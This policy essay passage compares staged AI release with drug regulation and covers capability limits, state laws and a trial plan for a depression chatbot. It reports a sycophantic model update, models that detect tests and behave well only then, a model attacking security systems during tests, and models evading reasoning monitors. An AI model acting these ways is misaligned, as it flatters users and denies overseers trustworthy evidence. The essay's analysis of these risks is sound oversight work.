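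The argument for staging also depends on developers looking for the right harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it so agreeable that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had first tried it on a small group, as supporters of staging recommend, but had given too much weight to whether users liked it. The company later admitted that the trials had looked good even though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

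The same month, OpenAI said it would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead rely on terms of service and monitoring (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Monitoring can catch a political campaign that breaks the rules, but it can't easily show whether conversations have changed how people vote.

Others want a regulator to approve the most capable models before release. This is often called an "FDA for AI", a phrase Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell used in the title of a 2024 paper. Another 2024 paper, *Certified Safe*, begins with a 1937 drug disaster. An American company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The disaster led Congress to pass the 1938 law on drug safety.

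*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme, borrowed mostly from aircraft certification, in which a developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its use. The scheme would be fairly easy to run because only a few companies can afford to train such models. It would also make those companies share information that the public lacks.

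The hardest part of an approval system would be deciding which experiments to require. A drug regulator can ask whether a sedative helps adults sleep, but no finite list of experiments covers everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this problem and warns that a company could avoid the rules by using a model internally without releasing it. Checking a model for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, is more practical than certifying that it is safe in general.

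A third group wants to delay the most capable systems. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan relies on a deal between the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies would share almost everything except their models' weights, so outsiders could check their work.

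This position appeals most to people who think that a mistake with superintelligence would be permanent. But some people will die waiting, as in Bostrom's surgery comparison. A long delay would help only if researchers used the time to make the technology safer and no country secretly kept developing it. The project's members admit that politicians may not listen.

The positions are partly compatible because they suit different dangers. Step-by-step release makes sense for an office assistant whose mistakes users can spot and correct, but much less for a model that could help someone cause an epidemic, because the first bad result might be a catastrophe.

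### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed adding a stage before any of these. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want to keep building smarter AI, but with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

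OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using *pretraining loss* to help set such limits. Pretraining is the first part of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N*

and *perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If a better model gives each one a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Laboratories would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

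Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but pointed out that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later part of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

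Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. If the limit covered only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his examples are convincing because they concern models that OpenAI had released. The 1934 dose limit for radiologists had a similar flaw, because it was based on visible skin damage and not on cancer. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: ability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much the AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to cheat, though companies would have more to disagree about.

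A voluntary limit doesn't bind a company that refuses to join. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation and has warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, partly to improve its security, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that developers can change the odds by how they train and test a model. If he is right, a short pause is more useful when a company has specific safety work to finish.

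### How far the medical comparison holds

Some of AI's harms appear quickly, as insulin's do, and a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. A drug company has to retrieve its tablets from pharmacies and patients' homes. Switching off a hosted model doesn't undo everything, since people may already have acted on its advice. Released model weights can't be taken back at all, much like a gene inserted with a virus.

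Other harms may take years to appear, as people change their habits. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in Poland before and after doctors began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and other changes may explain part of the fall. But if doctors do lose skill, a trial that measures only how well they work with AI will not detect it, and switching the AI off will reveal the loss without immediately repairing it.

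Consent is harder to obtain for AI releases than in medicine, where a patient can refuse an experimental drug. People whose data leaks in an AI-assisted attack had no say in the AI's release. Medicine also harms some bystanders, such as the relatives who caught polio from children vaccinated with Cutter's vaccine. With AI, bystanders may be the majority of those harmed, so users' agreement to the terms of service does very little to justify the risk.

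While Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide, any rival with a new sedative also had to go through the FDA to sell it in the United States. But an AI developer that voluntarily delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a good argument for rules that apply to everyone, though companies can also use it as an excuse not to wait. Clinical moratoria lasted for years even though they were mostly voluntary, but surgeons whose patients kept dying had little to gain by being first.

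The most serious difference is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in a simple way, with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs of this awareness than in the previous model.

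Suppose that a model breaks its rules in 10 per cent of real tasks, recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Testers will see

*10% × (1 − 0.9) = 1%*

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, running more tests of the same kind may only make testers more confident in the wrong figure. OpenAI ran a set of tests that tempted models to attack security systems instead of solving their assigned tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra may be much better behaved or better at recognising the tests, and the result alone can't show which.

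Monitoring real use would help, but it has limits too. OpenAI found that Astra-class models, when testers instructed them to, could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. Anthropic's incidents showed that a model's belief that it is in a test can itself be dangerous.

### What US state laws cover

Three states have laws for the largest AI developers, but none requires a regulator's approval before release. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

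| Stage | Duties under state law |
|---|---|
| Before release | Publish a safety framework (California, New York) |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments (California) |
| Limited or general access | Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release (California) |
| After an incident | Report it within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |
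| Every year | Undergo an independent audit, from 2028 (Illinois) |

The New York deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits, which no other state had required. California also protects employees who report serious dangers.

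Outside testing is the least regulated stage. California law doesn't count sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it as deployment. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a model entering another company's computers during a test, without hurting anyone, would probably not qualify. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants developers to be required to notify the affected organisations in such cases. He also wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules.

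California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the state of the art. Read literally, the law might not require a report on each of those models, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. OpenAI keeps two sets of rules for a related reason. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shows how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice, and explains that the company's older, internal rules don't depend on the laws' computing thresholds.

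### A plan for a mental health chatbot

Staging a release is easier when the developer chooses one medical use, such as offering a chatbot to adults with mild or moderate depression.

Some evidence suggests that this could work. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After eight weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 7.9 points among people with depression who used the chatbot, and by 4.2 among those who waited. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to exaggerate a treatment's benefit. Staff also read the conversations, and stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot.

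An earlier chatbot, Tessa, shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. It gave scripted replies, and in a trial of 700 women at risk of eating disorders it modestly reduced their worries about weight and shape. The US National Eating Disorders Association then offered it to the public. In 2023 the association took it down after users reported that it gave dieting advice. The company running it had added generative AI, so the public was using a different product from the one tested.

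General-purpose chatbots have been linked to worse harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility but has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

The following plan is an illustration based on these cases:

| Step | Users | Evidence needed to continue | Follow-up | Stop if |
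|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | Clinicians acting as patients | No dangerous reply in 3,000 crisis conversations | Four weeks, with long conversations | Any reply encourages self-harm |
| Supervised pilot | 100 adults, with staff reading every message | Symptoms improve and staff seldom correct replies | Eight weeks | The chatbot may have contributed to a serious harm |
| Randomised trial | 1,000 adults, half using an established self-help programme | Results at least as good as the programme's | Six months | Clearly more chatbot users get worse |
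| Limited access | 10,000 patients at clinics chosen at random to start first | No more crises than at clinics still waiting | One year | Crises exceed a limit set in advance, or reviewers blame the chatbot for one |
| General access | Adults with the same condition | Published results every year | As long as the service runs | An update fails the role-play tests or reports of harm rise |

Testing the chatbot on 3,000 crisis conversations would very probably expose a dangerous reply that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. The clinicians should vary the conversations and make them realistic, or the chatbot may pass because it recognises the test.

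The size of the randomised trial depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

*16 / d²*

people. Therabot's advantage over a waiting list was large, at almost 0.9, but an advantage over a good self-help programme might be only 0.2. That requires 400 people in each group, or 500 if a fifth drop out. With 400 in each group, the trial would also have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the share of people who get worse.

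Even with 10,000 patients, counting suicide attempts would not reveal a rare harm. If one patient in 100 would attempt suicide during the year anyway, chance could easily move the total from 100 to 80 or 120, so ten extra attempts caused by the chatbot would not stand out. Independent clinicians therefore need to read the conversations that came before each crisis, and patients have to agree to this in advance.

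Some users will have come to rely on the chatbot, so before switching it off, the company should have staff ready to contact them and arrange other care. If the underlying model changes substantially, the company should put the chatbot through role play and a supervised pilot again, to avoid a repeat of what happened with Tessa.

The plan excludes children. Lehane describes a California bill, SB 1119, that would require age checks, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use. Even the adult version would be illegal in Illinois, where a 2025 law bars companies from using AI to conduct therapy.

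The first four steps take about 21 months, not counting the time needed to find participants. If the chatbot works, thousands of people will go without it during that time. Many of them will turn to general-purpose chatbots instead. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, and ChatGPT had never been through a trial as a treatment for depression. It is too late for OpenAI to test ChatGPT on 100 of them first, but the company can still introduce new crisis safeguards to randomly chosen users and compare their outcomes with those of other users before extending the safeguards to everyone.
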